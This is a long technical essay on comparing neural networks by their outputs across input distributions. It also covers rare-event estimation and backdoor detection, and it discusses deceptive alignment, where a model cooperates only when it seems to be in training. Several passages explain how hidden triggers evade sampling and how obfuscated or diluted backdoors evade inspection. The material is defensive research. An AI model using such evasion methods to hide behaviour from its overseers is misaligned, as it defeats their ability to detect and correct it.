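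For linear networks with one input x, the discrepancy depends on the input distributions only through the average of x². If f(x) = ax and g(x) = bx, the mean squared difference under P is (a − b)² times that average. If the average is 10 per cent higher under Q, the mean squared difference is also 10 per cent higher for every such pair. With several inputs, the discrepancy depends only on the matrix of averages of their squares and products.

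*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a test. Its algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It uses both samples to build a list of features, chosen so that any network in the class can be approximated by a weighted sum of them. For each sample, it computes a matrix of the average products of pairs of features, then compares the two matrices. If they are close enough, it accepts and outputs a trained model. Otherwise it can reject, with no guarantee.

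The guarantee has two parts, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the algorithm accepts, then

error of its output under Q ≤ (smallest error in H under P) + λ + ε

where ε is a chosen tolerance and errors are root mean squares, including those in λ. And if the inputs from P and Q follow the same distribution, the algorithm accepts. The second part is needed because an algorithm that always rejected would satisfy the first.

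The method makes no assumption about which inputs Q produces, but it needs some limit on the size of the correct outputs under Q. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable. When P is suitably well behaved and its inputs are bounded, the running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units that squash their input smoothly into a fixed range). For a single ReLU unit, it grows exponentially in 1/ε. For a broad class of deeper networks, the exponent contains a factor that doubles with each layer.

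A company can't use the algorithm to certify a network it already has, because the guarantee covers only the model the algorithm trains. The algorithm may also reject a harmless shift, since it is guaranteed to accept only when there is no shift. And λ remains in the bound, so the correct labels may follow a new rule even if the algorithm accepts.

These methods avoid the need for correct labels from Q, which can be expensive. A functional distance needs no labels, so anyone with inputs from Q can measure d_Q directly, without estimating a density ratio or choosing a class of networks. The main practical argument for measuring under several distributions is that direct measurement is usually easier than proving that one measurement covers the rest.

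### When two language models must behave alike

Samples from Q are not always available, and one may still want to know when two separately trained models will be close. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, published in August, prove a theorem of this kind. Let f(x) and g(x) be the probabilities that two language models give to whole responses to a prompt x. Let p_f(x) and p_g(x) be the response distributions that their training aims at. If Q is the distribution of prompts in use, then

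E_{x∼Q} TV(f(x), g(x)) ≤ η + √(κ_f·ε_f/2) + √(κ_g·ε_g/2)

Here η is the average total variation between the two targets p_f and p_g under Q. The learning error ε_f is the average KL divergence from p_f to f over f's training prompts. κ_f is the largest density ratio of Q to those training prompts, so it measures how well training covered the prompts in use. ε_g and κ_g are the same quantities for g.

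The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between f and g by the sum of three distances: from f to its target, from that target to g's target, and from g's target to g. Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most √(KL/2), converts each model's learning error into a bound on the total variation between the model and its target. The density ratio converts this bound on training prompts into a bound on prompts in use, just as it converts a bound on d_P into a bound on d_Q.

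Suppose that ε is 0.02 and κ is 4 for both models, and η is 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. If κ is 100, each of the last two terms is 1 and the bound is uninformative, because total variation never exceeds 1. If some prompts in use lie outside the training prompts' support, no finite κ exists and the theorem does not apply.

Long responses are a problem even with perfect coverage. The learning error covers the whole response, so an average error of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. With κ = 1, each of the last two terms is then √(2/2) = 1. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes models similar than for calculating how similar they are. It does not depend on architecture, so two very different designs can behave alike if they learn similar targets well and their training covers the prompts in use.

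Nobody has measured η, ε or κ for the commercial models in the study, so Qiao and colleagues present the theorem as one possible reason why models become similar and don't claim that it explains their data. Applying it to chatbots also requires assuming that their training aims at a single target distribution. Companies train chatbots on human preferences and safety rules as well as on text, so it is not obvious what that distribution would be. The theorem also concerns responses drawn at random, whereas a model that always picks the most likely token can switch to a different response after a tiny change in its probabilities.

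### The same networks under different distributions

In the toy case from Wu and colleagues, where inputs come from a square, the second and third versions disagree 84.8 per cent of the time under the bell-shaped distribution and 92.0 per cent under the uniform one. This pair disagrees most under the uniform distribution, but the first and second versions disagree most under the bell-shaped one. The top pair leads by less than one percentage point in each case, so the change in order matters less than the change in the rates.

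The ratio between the two densities limits how far these measurements can differ, but only loosely. The corners of the square are about 1,400 times likelier under the uniform distribution than under the bell-shaped one, while the centre is about 5.8 times likelier under the bell-shaped one. The first and third versions disagree on 8.3 per cent of uniform inputs, so they can disagree on at most 5.8 times that share, or 48 per cent, of bell-shaped inputs. The actual figure is 14 per cent. Multiplying that figure by 1,400 to limit the disagreement on uniform inputs gives far more than 100 per cent, so the limit is useless in that direction.

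With language models, choosing a distribution means choosing prompts. In March 2026, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compared 552 publicly available models. They took 10,000 prompts with ready-made responses from Tulu 3, a public training collection, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each response. If u_s is the difference between two models' logarithms for the s-th response y_s, and ū is the average of these differences, then

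KL_P(f‖g) ≈ (1/2N) · Σ_s (u_s − ū)²

where P is the distribution of the prompts and N is their number. For four responses with differences of 2, 0, −1 and −1, the average is 0 and the estimate is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75. Each model becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, and software can draw a map of all 552 by placing models with similar lists close together. Families such as Llama and Qwen form visible clusters.

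The method generates no text, but it assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the ready-made responses. Oyama and colleagues checked the approximation against KL estimates from responses that the models generated themselves. The rank correlation was 0.94 for pairs drawn from eight models and 0.83 in a second test with 24 models and fewer prompts. Before computing the distances, they raised the lowest 2 per cent of the log-probabilities to a common floor so that extreme values would not dominate. This is sensible for a map of typical behaviour, but it shrinks the rare, large differences that someone searching for triggers needs to find.

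Some of the work was repeated with a second collection, Infinity-Instruct. One of the models, Teleut-7b, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B retrained on Tulu 3. Retraining raised the average log-probability of the Tulu 3 responses by 43.3 and lowered that of the Infinity-Instruct responses by 9.9, so testing on only one collection would have missed one of these changes. Another small model showed the same pattern, while a version of Llama that received a further round of Tulu training became worse at predicting both collections.

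The listed risks can also occur together, such as a fraud wave during the holidays. Oyama and colleagues offer some evidence that the effects of combinations can be predictable. They altered every prompt by adding "Let's think step by step", by repeating the prompt, or by doing both, and recorded how each model's list of log-probabilities changed. The sum of the changes from the two single alterations predicted the change from the combination with a median relative error of 6 per cent. They tried only these two alterations, both mild.

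Qiao and colleagues compared 32 models, including closed commercial ones, on 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. They turned each response into an embedding and, for each pair of models, averaged the distances between their embeddings for the same prompt. Newer models were closer to other companies' models, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and average distance. This trend and most of the ranking of distances stayed the same with three other embedding models.

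The comparison used only one set of prompts. Only 421 of the 10,000 prompts, or 4.2 per cent, come from the two programming benchmarks. If programming tasks made up half of the set, they would have about 12 times their present weight, and the distance between two models could be up to 12 times larger. One therefore can't tell from the published distances whether two models that look alike on this set would also look alike to programmers.

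### Who chooses the distributions?

The obvious objection is that someone has to choose the distributions, and a different choice could give a different answer. A company could compare its new model with its old one on 20 distributions and publish only the three on which they look closest. It could also train the new model to match the old one only on the published distributions.

Choosing a single distribution, or the set S for a worst-case distance, is no less arbitrary than choosing a list, and a list at least makes the choice explicit. If a critic thinks the bank has forgotten payments in foreign currencies, the bank can add a distribution for them without changing the existing figures. The distance on any mixture of the listed distributions is at most the largest distance on the list, so critics don't have to argue about the weights, only about what is missing.

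The bank can guard against selective reporting by fixing the list of distributions before it sees the candidate networks, letting someone other than the supplier choose the list, and publishing every result. It can describe the distributions publicly but draw new inputs for each test, so that a supplier can't train on the exact test inputs. The supplier could still train on the distributions themselves, but that is harmless if the list covers what matters. Keeping a few distributions secret would make such training harder, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether those few are sensible.

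Testing more distributions takes more inputs. To be 95 per cent confident that the estimates for ten distributions are all within 0.01 of their true values, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 30,000 inputs for each, or 300,000 in total, compared with 18,400 for a single distribution. For language models, Oyama and colleagues show that a fixed number of responses usually gives the most accurate estimates when each response is to a different prompt, provided that new prompts are free.

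The list may not need to be very long. When Qiao and colleagues analysed how the differences between models varied from prompt to prompt, a single pattern accounted for 63 per cent of the variation and five patterns for 77 per cent. They suggest that a smaller set of prompts might be enough, though they haven't tested one. Such a set would represent the differences common among these 32 models, but it would not be designed to find a difference that only one model has.

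Once the list of distributions is public, a supplier who wants to hide something can choose a trigger that none of them ever produces, such as a payment with a particular 20-digit reference number. The distance between f and g is then zero under every listed distribution and every mixture of them, so drawing more samples won't reveal the difference. Adding distributions helps only if one of them happens to produce the trigger, and the bank has no reason to test any one of the 10^20 possible reference numbers rather than another.

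## The case that comparing outputs is not enough

Suppose g differs from f only on payments with the supplier's secret 20-digit reference number, and every 20-digit number is equally likely under P. Then d_P(f,g) is at most 10^−20, because scores differ by at most 1. With a 30-digit number, the distance would be at most 10^−30. The supplier can therefore meet any positive limit the bank sets by using a long enough number, and the network will still fail on payments with that number. The bank would need about three million years to try every 20-digit number at a million a second.

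On this view, a sample of outputs can never settle whether a network is safe, so someone also has to examine how the network computes its outputs. Simple arithmetic shows that samples miss rare differences, but it is much less certain that examining the network will find them.

### What a clean sample proves

If f and g differ on an input from P with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − p)^n. For the rare kind of payment, p is 0.001, and

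0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A tester who draws 1,000 payments therefore has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no difference, and one who draws 3,000 still has a 5 per cent chance.

Suppose the tester draws n inputs and finds no difference. If the probability of a difference is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that p is at most about 3/n. For 18,400 inputs, this bound is about 0.00016. It is far below the 0.01 margin from Hoeffding's inequality because it uses the fact that the sample contained no differences.

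The limit never reaches zero, though. Three million clean samples bring it down to one in a million, and a service that answers a billion requests a day could still give 1,000 wrong answers a day. The limit also holds only for inputs drawn from P, and someone who knows the trigger can submit it every time.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a behaviour much rarer than 1/n almost never appears in n samples. The estimate is therefore almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. At a billion requests a day, a behaviour with the first probability would occur about every ten days, and one with the second about once in 270 million years.

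### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The bank could check whether the network is treating each incoming payment strangely, so it doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a game between an attacker and a defender. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. All the classifiers in the game output yes or no and belong to a known class F.

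1. The attacker chooses the distribution P and an original classifier f from F.
2. A random draw from P fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a second classifier g from F with D_P(f,g) ≤ ε but g(x*) ≠ f(x*).
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input from P, or g with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of one classifier and can sample any number of inputs from P, labelled by that classifier, but never sees the other classifier. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy. If the attacker fails to produce a valid g, the defender wins whenever the coin toss selects g. For numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest limiting the mean squared difference to ε and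 requiring the outputs to differ by at least 1 at the trigger.

The defender gets to see the suspicious input because detecting a backdoor without it looks hopeless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects from the model alone.

The trigger has to be drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. Otherwise the attacker could take any two classifiers that differ on a single input and call either of them the original. For example, let F contain the classifiers that output yes on exactly one 20-digit number, and let P be uniform over these numbers. An attacker who knows x* from the start picks the f that outputs yes only on x*, and a g that outputs yes only on some other random number. In both cases, the defender sees a classifier that outputs yes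 on one random number, together with an unrelated number on which it almost certainly outputs no. The defender can't tell the two cases apart and can only guess.

If the attacker has to choose f before knowing the trigger, the defender wins almost every time. The function f almost certainly outputs "no" on the trigger, so g has to output "yes" there. A "yes" on the number being tested is then nearly conclusive evidence that the function is g, because f outputs "yes" on a random number with probability 10^−20.

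### How rare the difference has to be

Christiano and colleagues prove that, when the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(v·ε) )

where v is again the VC dimension, this time of F. The symbol Θ means that the failure rate lies between two fixed multiples of v·ε when v is large. Guessing gives the 1/2. To do much better, the defender needs ε to be small compared with 1/v.

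To see why the defender can't do better than this, suppose F can label some set of v inputs in every possible way. Let v − 1 of them have probability ε each, and let the last have all the remaining probability. The attacker picks f's labels at random and, if the trigger is one of the v − 1 rare inputs, flips only the trigger's label. The new labelling is also uniformly random, so the defender can't tell it from the original. The trigger is a rare input with probability (v − 1)·ε, and in that case the defender loses half the time.

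In the other direction, the proof gives a strategy that relies on small samples missing rare differences. The defender draws m − 1 inputs from P, labels them with the classifier it received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. If f and g agree on every input in the sample, the labels match f's even if g produced them, so the defender is predicting the label f would give. If the classifier it received gives a different label, that suggests the input is the trigger.

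If m is about 1/(5ε), the probability of drawing any contaminated samples is at most 1/5. The defender repeats the procedure with new samples and takes a majority vote. With r votes, the probability that contaminated samples spoil at least a quarter of the votes is at most e^(−r/200), which is below 1 per cent for 1,000 votes.

Voting can't remove the other source of error. Even when every label in the sample is f's, the prediction may be wrong, because some inputs are hard to predict from any sample of that size. A classical learning algorithm keeps this error rate to at most v/m, and it follows that the total failure rate is at most about 15·v·ε. For the classifiers that Ben-David and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews, v was 1,601, so with ε at one in a million the defender fails at most 2.4 per cent of the time. Neural networks are much harder to defend. A companion post from the Alignment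 Research Center (ARC), *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, puts a neural network's VC dimension, v, near its number of parameters. For a billion parameters, the bound guarantees a failure rate below 5 per cent only if ε is under about 3 × 10^−12.

Another strategy in the paper uses functional distance directly. The defender picks a classifier h at random from F, with probability proportional to e^(−m·D_P(h,g)), which favours classifiers close to g, the one it received. It then checks whether h agrees with g on the suspicious input. By the triangle inequality, D_P(h,f) and D_P(h,g) differ by at most ε, so sampling near g instead of near f changes the probability of any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), or about 1.22 when m = 1/(10ε). If most classifiers near f agree with f on the trigger, then so do most of those near g, and h will probably disagree with g there.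 The guarantee is only slightly weaker than for voting.

The voting strategy uses only outputs, so the theorem shows that outputs can be enough for a defender who has the suspicious input, knows that the classifier comes from a simple class, and faces a random trigger. However, the algorithm behind the theorem can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class is as rich as all polynomial-size circuits.

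### A defence that looks inside

Decision trees have a defence that requires no samples. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input's bits and gives its answer at a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k (after k questions) with probability 2^−k. The defender rejects a suspicious input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose both trees have at most 1,000 leaves and disagree on at most one input in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Let the trigger reach depth a in f and depth b in g. Every input that gives the same answers along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and g disagree on it. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2^−20, and f has at most 1,000 leaves, so a random input gets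 that deep in f less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The trigger is a random input relative to f, so a is almost always below 20 and b is then above 20. Rejecting every input that reaches depth 20 or more in g therefore catches at least 99.9 per cent of triggers and raises a false alarm on less than 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs. To bound the disagreement at one in a trillion by sampling, a tester would need about three trillion clean comparisons.

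Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it uses how the classifier arrives at its answer. They also describe an example, found by Thomas Read, of how it can fail. Let f output 1 when the last two bits are both 1. Let g do the same, but also output 1 on the input that has a 0 at the end and a 1 everywhere else. Written in the obvious way, g contains a part that is active on almost no random inputs, and a defender who looks for rarely used parts will find it. But g can be rewritten as a logically equivalent formula in which every operation receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. No part of this formula looks rarely used, so the defender would have to rewrite it before the search could work.

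### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where an AI system might learn to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, g is the deceptive one, P is the training distribution, and x* is an input on which g stops cooperating. Letting the defender see the input is reasonable because developers can monitor a model while it runs.

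The theorem seems to imply that a defence exists for a model trained on roughly as many examples as it has parameters. If g differed from f on more than about one in every v training inputs, the difference would show up during training, and training would tend to remove it. So ε is probably small compared with 1/v, as the theorem requires.

The authors doubt that this defence would carry over, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than being drawn at random. The voting strategy trains new models on samples that leave the trigger out, but a new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The votes would then agree with g, and the deception would go undetected. Choosing a more typical model from the neighbourhood of g has a similar weakness, since such methods may favour deceptive strategies.

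They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the part of the model that determines that training is over. Developers can also watch the whole training process, which could help even if the finished model is impossible to interpret. But there are few examples of mechanistic defences beyond decision trees, and none for large neural networks.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

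Knowledge of a network's structure can also help to estimate how often something happens that no sample contains. In its post on competing with sampling, the Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds with probability one in a million, and the structure of the model and the detector shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

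10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Estimating this directly would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

The second figure is optimistic, because a million samples miss a one-in-a-million condition 37 per cent of the time. Whether the three conditions are independent matters much more. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would have probability 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would contain only about three cases. Someone hiding a trigger has a strong incentive to make rare conditions coincide. Independence therefore has to be established by a correct analysis of the network, and the reduction in samples is only as reliable as that analysis.

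ARC wants an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from a description of its structure, at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose its initial estimate of the average is zero, and it then tests 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Without a structural reason for the pattern, it should revise its estimate to 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. By the end of 2025, ARC had reported success mainly on networks with random weights, and partial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate. The post adds that realistic inputs make the problem harder,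 because facts such as how often people ask for help with homework have to come from data and can't be found by analyzing the model.

Wu and Hilton tested less ambitious methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple distributions of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a given token would be the model's highest-scoring output. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

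One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output likelier:

Pr_{x∼P}( rare output ) = E_{x∼Q} [ (P(x)/Q(x)) · 1(rare output on x) ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the rare output occurs and 0 otherwise. This is the same correction as for oversampled payments, but here a search guided by the model's gradients finds out which inputs to oversample. The other approach works with activations, the values that a network computes between input and output. It records them just before the output, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat a baseline that stood in for ordinary sampling.

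Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that produces the rare output. The recombination method doesn't need to find one, but it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. Both methods also seem to depend on partial signs, such as a score that rises as an input gets closer to the trigger. A network that reacts only when all 20 digits match may give no such signs.

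*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) added a method that approaches the rare output in stages. It starts from a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations are kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1^9 = 10^−9. The method draws the activations from a fitted distribution, so the estimate can be wrong if real inputs produce a different distribution.

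Which method did best depended on how heavily the score penalized errors in each direction. Wu and Hilton used the score p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. The recombination method could score best under penalties like this because it tends to overestimate. When errors in both directions were penalized about equally, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. A bank that fears missing a trigger would accept some overestimation, but a bank that has to investigate every alarm might not.

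Rare outputs can also come from the randomness in a language model's responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sampling harmful responses from that version, and reweighting them to estimate how often the original would produce them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) uses internal activations to decide which partial responses to sample from more heavily. The estimates are still rough. In one set of tests, two versions of this method that used the same layer but differed in another setting gave average estimates of about 5 and 12 in 100,000.

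### Close outputs with different internals

A small functional distance, measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee that two networks work in the same way. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this for networks that turn each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and hold another list for each label. To get a label's logit, the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their representations are varied enough, each network's representations are a linear transformation of the other's.

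Two networks can give nearly the same probabilities even when their representations are far from linearly related. In the proof, both networks place their labels around a circle, but in a different order, so "cat" might be next to "dog" in one and next to "ship" in the other. On every input, both networks give the highest probability to the same label. Lengthening the label vectors raises that probability and shrinks the others towards zero. The KL divergence also shrinks, but each network keeps its own order of labels. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation that would be 1 for linearly related representations stayed at or below 0.001.

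Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers that represented each image with only two numbers, so that the representations could be plotted. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another with nearly the same test loss, they lay between the cars and the horses. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so this pair is evidence that networks with similar performance can have different internals, and it tells us little about networks whose outputs are close.

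In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparing internals can reveal behaviour that ordinary prompts miss. They studied 33 language models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts about baking, for example, and others had learned to give bad medical advice. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations over the first few tokens. They then translated this average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. The words and the exaggerated responses often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning.

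To measure how useful this was, they had GPT-5 guess what each model had learned. With the activation results and five prompts to both models, it identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. Without the activation results, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30 per cent of the models with the activation results and 1 per cent without them.

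The signal was probably so clear because the training data were uniform. If every example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards baking. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data weakened the signal enough that GPT-5 no longer reliably identified the purpose of the training. An attacker who knows about the method could therefore dilute the training data, although this also weakened what some models learned. General training as a chatbot left little or no signal. None of the models had a single rare trigger hidden in it, so the result doesn't show that the method would find one.

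### When an internal difference matters

One could reply that an internal difference matters only if it changes the output on some input. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output on any input, so it could not harm any of the bank's customers. If so, internals matter only as evidence about outputs that nobody has checked.

The example from Nielsen and colleagues supports this. Changing the order of the labels around the circle also changes how the network ranks the labels below the most probable one, so the outputs do differ. KL divergence barely reflects this difference because those labels have almost no probability. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between outputs, based on how differences in log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels. It stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, and they prove that a small value guarantees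 similar representations. For the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the distances were too large to guarantee any similarity.

The reply is right about what does harm, but it doesn't help a tester much, since only one input in 10^20 may reveal the difference. Inspecting the network is useful if it narrows the search. In the study by Minder and colleagues, GPT-5 formed a guess from the activations and then tested it by prompting the two models, and the five prompts raised its success rate from 82 to 91 per cent. The bank could do the same by looking for parts of g that have no counterpart in f, working out which payments would activate them, and running both networks on those payments. Many of the differences it finds will be harmless, because two networks can differ internally just from training with different random seeds, but the outputs will show which ones matter.

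The reply also depends on the network staying unchanged. In the first section's example, the weights (1, −1, 2, 3) and (1000, −1, 0.002, 3) compute the same function, and both networks output 2 when the input is 1. If further training adds 0.001 to the third weight of each, the first network outputs 2.001 and the second outputs 3. So a bank that plans to retrain a network after buying it has a reason to look at the weights even if the outputs match on every input.

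## Whether networks that agree on one distribution agree on others

The supplier's 20-digit trigger shows that two networks can agree on almost every input from P and still disagree on every input from another distribution Q. But the supplier hid that difference on purpose. It is less clear how often untampered networks that agree on one distribution disagree on another, and the four views on which inputs to use depend on the answer. A good sample of realistic inputs is enough for most purposes if networks that agree on those inputs usually agree on others too. If they often disagree on others, such a sample is a poor guide to how they compare on anything except realistic inputs.

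### Early results: one network trained many times

The first clear evidence is from 2019 and 2020 and comes from networks that were small by today's standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

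Every copy had an accuracy between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new pairs from MNLI, which is P here. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs and disagreed on 6.9 per cent. With error rates of about 16 per cent, they could have disagreed on up to 32 per cent.

The second distribution, Q, came from HANS, a diagnostic collection for detecting networks that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for the pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where the words match but the implication doesn't hold, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

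McCoy and colleagues don't report disagreement rates on HANS, but the accuracies put bounds on them. HANS has only two labels, so two copies disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, and only then. The best and worst copies must therefore disagree on 50 to 60 per cent of the pairs with matching words.

The copies were fairly consistent on the other five categories of HANS, so an unfamiliar distribution does not always make the networks disagree much. Sometimes the copies were consistent because they all failed. In one category, the second sentence repeats a continuous run of words from the first, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". No copy scored above 14 per cent on these pairs, so no two copies can disagree on more than 28 per cent of them.

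Some of the measured variation between training runs is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 after removing test-set noise. The larger model's standard deviation fell only from 2.24 to an estimated 2.08, so most of its variation was not test-set noise. The spread on HANS is also too large to be noise. On the most variable category, accuracies had a mean of 28 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 points. Test-set noise alone would produce that spread only if the category had about 14 examples, and it has thousands.

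The copies that did well on this category also differ from the others in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. The weights therefore showed a difference between the groups that accuracy on MNLI did not.

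### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on new inputs from P. These networks may behave differently under Q, and which one the procedure returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

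Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and let D be the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5 per cent.

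D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one set of pretrained weights. They compared the copies on ImageNet (P) and on ObjectNet (Q), a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The last column in the table divides each disagreement rate by the average error rate, the first correction described in the section on measures.

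| Networks and pictures | Disagreement | Error rate | Disagreement divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16.0% | 24.1% | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 74.1% | 0.69 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 6.4% | 13.8% | 0.46 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 25.3% | 48.0% | 0.53 |

Disagreement at least tripled in both cases, but the error rate rose almost as steeply, so the last column barely changes. Part of the rise in disagreement comes from the choice of objects. The ResNet-50 copies already disagreed on 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet pictures of objects that also appear in ObjectNet. Most of the extra disagreement on ObjectNet may therefore only reflect harder pictures, on which networks make more mistakes and so disagree more often.

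That explanation works less well for artificially damaged pictures. On heavily pixelated versions of ImageNet, the ResNet-50 copies averaged 19.7 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 0.1 points on the originals. With 50,000 pictures, test-set noise would account for less than 0.2 points. Some copies were therefore better than others at classifying pixelated pictures, and their accuracy on the originals did not reliably predict which ones.

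D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical imaging and language models. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. BERT models that scored almost alike on a sentence-similarity task differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between a model's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

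Most of these results compare networks with equal accuracy, which is a weaker condition than agreement. The ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary pictures, so a tester comparing their outputs would have noticed a difference before trying ObjectNet. The BERT copies come closer to the case that worries the bank, but their 6.9 per cent disagreement is still far more than a careful buyer would accept.

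### Agreement along a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compared hundreds of image classifiers with many different architectures, and asked whether the agreement between two networks on P predicts their agreement on Q. For most shifts it did. After a standard rescaling, the points for different pairs of networks fell close to a straight line:

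Φ⁻¹(1 − D_Q(f,g)) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(1 − D_P(f,g)) + b

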